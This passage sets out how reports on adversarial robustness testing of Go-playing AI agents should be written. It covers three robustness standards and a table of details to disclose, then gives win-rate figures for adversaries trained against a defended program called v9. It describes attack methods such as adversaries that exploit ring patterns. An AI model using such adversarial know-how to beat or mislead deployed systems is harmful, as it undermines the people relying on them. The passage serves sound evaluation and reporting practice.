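"We found no weaknesses" means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers looked and what they were looking for. Tseng and colleagues use three standards for a robust agent. It should not make disastrous mistakes that a human would avoid, an attacker should need a lot of compute to train an adversary that beats it, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by thinking for longer. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a report should make clear which one it is testing. It should also give the following details:

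| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Where the ordinary partners came from, and how many there were | A clean record limits the failure rate only for partners like them |
| The attacker's access to the agent | An attacker who can run the agent's network can plan around its replies |
| The compute used, including any training the adversary inherited | A few hundred GPU-days can be enough if they build on thousands of earlier ones |
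| The search method and where it started | Different starting points led to ring attacks and to the gift of two stones |
| Whether the adversary was fresh | Defended programs usually beat the adversaries they trained against |
| The agent's own settings | The atari-adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when its victim searched more deeply |
| How the same search did against agents with known weaknesses | Without this, nobody can tell how much a failed search means |

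The atari-adversary was trained to attack v9, the program that came out of nine rounds of attack and defence. It could run v9's network but had no access to its weights. It started from an early adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, and trained for about 1,400 GPU-days in total. It won 81% of games when v9 used 512 visits per move and 4% when v9 used 4,096.

The last adversary from those nine rounds, a9, won 59% of games against v9 at 4,096 visits. The report would need to include both attacks, because a reader who saw only the other one might conclude that v9 is nearly safe at that setting.
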